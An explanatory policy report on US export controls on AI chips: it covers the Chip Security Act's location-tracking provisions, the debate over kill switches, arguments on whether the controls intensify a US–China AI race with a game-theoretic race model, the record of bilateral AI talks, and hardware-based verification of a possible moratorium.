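Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and a bipartisan House group introduced a companion bill six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The original bill required a location verification mechanism on export-controlled AI chips. It also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

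The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a more flexible version of the bill in March 2026. The vote was unanimous, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). Under the main provisions, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. The department would choose the mechanism, and either pings or periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify.

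The text also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Read literally, this would rule out the hardened security modules that CNAS wants chipmakers to develop.

Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, which is why nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and notes that the 2025 version had shorter ones.

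In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two related ones to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Congress has passed this defense bill every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the final approval needed to include the three measures, according to Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The full package was due within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

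The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

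Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The Commerce Department's choice between them matters because the CSET researchers found inventory tools, among other methods, insufficiently secure.

### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors and a former particle physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request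 for comment.

Foster's is the only account of those conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia's own product supports his basic technical point. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and signal delay to assess whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

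On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to fight smuggling, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date.

The software shows that Nvidia can measure location for a large number of cooperative customers. It is harder to know whether the measurements can be trusted when the owner is a smuggler, and the association can fairly call that use "untested". The 100,000 GPUs covered are also at most about 1% of the world's total, which Epoch AI's figures imply was about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

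Nvidia has changed its position on whether its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports.

### Tracking a chip and switching it off

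Officials can use a ping to locate a chip, but disabling the chip takes an additional mechanism, and much of the opposition to tracking is about that mechanism. Reuters reported that Foster originally planned rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from booting up. Faisal's summary of the bill going into the defense package mentions only tracking and inventories.

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit. He cited the security flaws that researchers found in the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in government access.

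The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that pings create neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The software would reveal a chip's approximate region but nothing about the models or data on it. Data-center operators already collect more sensitive information, such as each chip's power use. This argument seems right for pings.

That answer is weaker for CNAS's operating license, which is effectively a kill switch. CNAS says its design needs no secret monitoring or insecure backdoor, and buyers would know about the license in advance. But anyone who took over the renewal system could shut down data centers in many countries at once. A foreign customer might also worry about the US government's own control of the system, since officials could withhold keys during a trade dispute as well as from smugglers.

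## Do the controls worsen a US–China race?

A week after BIS issued the October 2022 rules, people who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) were debating whether the rules would increase it. Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), started the discussion with *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many AI safety researchers read. He expected the rules to end nearly all sales of the best chips to China, but could not tell whether they would hold back Chinese AI by years or by decades. He thought they might eventually produce a powerful Chinese AI industry that does not depend on the United States.

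Clare was also unsure how the rules would affect the chance of war. If the two economies depend less on each other, each has less to lose from a conflict, though he noted that the evidence that trade keeps the peace is "surprisingly mixed". But the moment when one power overtakes another may be especially dangerous, and the controls might postpone it. He asked whether the tension would damage cooperation on pandemics, climate change and the use of space. He reached no overall verdict on existential risk.

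His commenters were more willing to make predictions. The commenter aogara guessed that the rules would slow Chinese AI by a few years but reduce US influence, because once China made its own GPUs, Washington could no longer use them to press for safety standards. Geoffrey Miller, who had taught students at a Chinese university, thought Beijing would take the rules as a sign that the United States saw itself in an arms race, and would invest more as a result. When aogara wrote that China "more or less does not care" about existential risk from AI, another commenter, ofer, asked for evidence that the US government cared more, and cited principles from a Beijing research institute that call for avoiding a "malicious AI race".

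### The case that the controls do harm

Critics of the controls worry first about how Beijing interprets them. In March 2023, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-around containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chow reported that in July 2026 Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the US to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". Governments routinely denounce sanctions, so these statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" gives them little reason to doubt that the US wants to contain China. A government that thinks a rival wants to keep it permanently behind has a motive to hurry, and perhaps to neglect safety.

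The controls may also have given Chinese chip designers the customers they lacked. Gregory Allen set out this criticism in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Nvidia and AMD had better chips, so Chinese designers could not win the customers they needed to catch up. A ban on the American chips removes that competition. Allen answered that the October rules also denied China the software and machines it would need to make competitive chips. Another forum commenter, Wei Dai, gave the example of CodeGeeX, a Chinese language model that aogara had cited as trained entirely on Chinese chips. It ran on Huawei processors that TSMC manufactured, and the new rules stopped TSMC from making them.

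Paul Scharre of CNAS made a related objection in *Foreign Policy* in January 2023. He argued that the United States should keep China dependent on American chips while denying it the equipment to make its own. As long as Chinese developers rely on Nvidia, Washington can threaten to cut them off, but it loses that threat once it imposes a ban.

Critics also expect the dispute over chips to spoil talks about safety. At the first formal meeting on AI between American and Chinese officials, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side protested against US restrictions. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that the science was advancing while the relationship was "falling in the wrong direction", which made it harder to manage the risks together.

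### What defenders reply

Allen argued in 2023 that the controls did not cause China's drive for chip independence, because it had begun years earlier. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan led to a target of making 70% of its own chips by 2025. This answers the claim that the October rules created the goal, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that they strengthened it. Earlier American export restrictions had also helped harden Beijing's resolve, including the temporary cutoff of the telecom company ZTE in 2018 and the restrictions on Huawei from 2019. The October rules changed the incentives of private buyers as well as planners. Before the rules, a company like Alibaba had little commercial reason to choose a slower Chinese chip.

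Another defense of the controls is that a larger American lead leaves room for caution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for the controls mainly in terms of power in January 2025. He wrote that the controls could determine whether the world has one leading AI power or two, and that a temporary lead might become a lasting one. In April he connected the lead to safety, writing that democracies with a clear lead could "spend" part of it on learning how AI models work before building much more powerful ones. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls restrict.

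The US government has mostly not used its lead to be more cautious about AI. In January 2025, when American companies were ahead, President Trump revoked the requirement to report large training runs. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Companies cannot easily use a national lead to slow down either, because their closest competitors are usually other American companies. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI and Google could take its customers long before DeepSeek did. The government would have to slow all of them together. A lead over China would not make anyone want such a rule, but it would make one easier to defend, because opponents could not so easily argue that China was about to overtake the US.

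Defenders also say that a few developers can agree on limits more easily than many. That seems right, but the controls have not removed the leading Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu still release strong models. Developers also work outside the US and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programs were presumably far from the frontier.

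Finally, the United States can offer chips in negotiations, as it has already done. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said resuming H20 sales was part of an agreement to get rare earth magnets from China. But the United States got no safety commitment in return. Offering chips also works only while China wants them, and Beijing later kept its companies from buying the H200. That could have been a negotiating tactic, but it is also what one would expect from Scharre's argument.

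### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that helps explain why thoughtful people disagree about whether the controls worsen a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

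A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

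Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking does not pay as long as Δ is at least *s* × *e*, so the leader can afford a safety level of

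*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

up to the maximum of 1. Amodei's argument and the critics' argument are both in this formula. A longer lead lets the leader be safer, and more enmity makes it less safe.

For example, a lead of 0.3 with enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.6, or a 40% chance of disaster. If export controls widen the lead to 0.4 and enmity stays the same, the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If enmity also doubles to 1, the chance rises to 60%. The controls help if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than enmity, but nobody has measured either effect.

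The paper's general formulas average over all possible leads. With µ set to 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

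More enmity between teams always increases the danger. Adding teams usually increases it too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or any other team's.

In the table's right-hand column, the effects of going from five teams to two and doubling enmity cancel out, leaving the chance of disaster at 67%.

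The controls have probably raised enmity between the two governments without clearly reducing the number of serious competitors. They may also have made both sides more secretive, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects of racing in general. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger tends to fall when teams know less about each other. But they note that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, and teams that trust each other could agree to take more precautions than they would in the model's equilibrium.

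The controls widen the gap between American and Chinese developers, but they may not widen the lead, Δ, which is the gap between the top two teams of any nationality. If both teams are American, a weaker DeepSeek does not make the leader any safer. The US–China gap would matter more if the US government made its companies act as one team.

The model assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range, feels the same enmity toward every other team, and knows exactly how dangerous its own shortcuts are. Real developers disagree about the danger, and they may respond to losing in ways the model's equilibrium doesn't capture. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a race game acted less safely when they fell behind. Players in an experiment are a poor proxy for governments, but the finding is a concern for a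 policy meant to keep China behind.

### The record since 2023

| Year | US chip policy | Chinese countermeasures | Government talks on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Tighter chip test in October | Ban on Micron chips in critical infrastructure; export licensing for gallium, germanium and graphite | Biden and Xi agree to start talks |
| 2024 | New limits on memory chips and equipment in December | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | One meeting in Geneva; Biden and Xi agree that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
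| 2025 | Halt to H20 sales, then a reversal | Export licensing for rare earths | No second round |
| 2026 | Easier H200 sales; limits on overseas rentals in November | Threat of countermeasures in November | New AI dialogue and incident channel |

China has clearly retaliated for some of the controls. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* links the first round of US rules to China's ban on Micron, an American memory maker, and to its export licensing of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. CSIS thought China was unlikely to respond in kind to the October 2023 revision, but China announced export licensing for graphite three days later. China's December 2024 ban on mineral exports came one day after new US controls.

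The rare earth measures are harder to attribute to the chip controls. China introduced the first of them in April 2025 in response to President Trump's tariffs. It announced much broader ones in October, soon after the US extended its Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, and each side suspended its newest measures for a year. China's retaliation therefore led the US to suspend an export control, though not the chip controls.

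Chinese state investment in chips grew both before and after 2022. The national fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019, and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in its third in 2024. The second phase was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. But the third phase is meant to last 15 years, compared with 10 for the earlier ones, so the acceleration may be smaller than it appears. These figures also exclude spending by local governments and private companies, and the controls probably had their largest effect on private demand.

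US–China talks on AI stalled after Geneva and resumed under Trump. At their Washington summit in September 2026, he and Xi agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China called dialogue with the US an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

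In November 2026, a new export control tested whether the talks could survive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the launch of the dialogue by November 11, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. The rule requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, whom that title quotes, also accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads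 of state" and threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi spoke of managing differences, and the chip dispute remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

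Chip controls have not made US–China talks on AI impossible. In November 2023, one month after the US tightened its rules, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the US tightened them again. Washington's easing of H200 sales could explain why talks went further in 2026, but by then the two countries also had a trade truce, AI systems were far more capable, and prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation. Tariffs, Taiwan and a change of president affected the relationship too. In July 2024, for instance, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. There is no comparable period without chip controls, so nobody can tell how much more the two governments would have agreed to without them.

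### Could chips help the two sides cooperate?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The US and China would each still want proof that the other was keeping to it.

Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues (2025) proposed one way to provide this in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Their design, flexHEG, adds a second processor that monitors an AI chip's use and checks it against a set of rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both processors and responds to tampering, for example by disabling the chip. The rules are software, so the parties to an agreement could update them as AI changes.

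Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^27 operations before it had passed a safety test. The monitoring processors in a data center could count the operations in each training run and exchange signed totals. At the limit, they would stop the run unless the developer supplied a certificate that the model had passed. Neither government would have to see the other's models or data. If both governments had to sign any change to the rules, neither could use the system to shut down the other's data centers. With CNAS's operating license, by contrast, whoever issues the licenses could do so alone.

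In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra information about a rival makes a race more dangerous if the teams keep racing. But verification is meant to let them hold each other to an agreement and stop racing.

Both sides would have to trust the hardware, and Beijing already distrusts American chips. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. The Center for AI Safety may be right that checking a chip's location requires no backdoor, but Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American assurance. Washington's promotion of a hardware feature as a way to enforce export controls also makes a similar feature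 harder to present as neutral.

Publishing the design would help, but a factory can make a chip that differs from its published design, so each side would need to inspect samples and know roughly how many chips the other has. Any agreement would fail to cover smuggled chips and older ones without the monitoring processor. It would also fail to cover Huawei's chips unless China built the same mechanism into them and let Americans check it. China would presumably demand the same access to American chips and data centers in return. If the controls speed up decoupling, more chips would fall outside the agreement.
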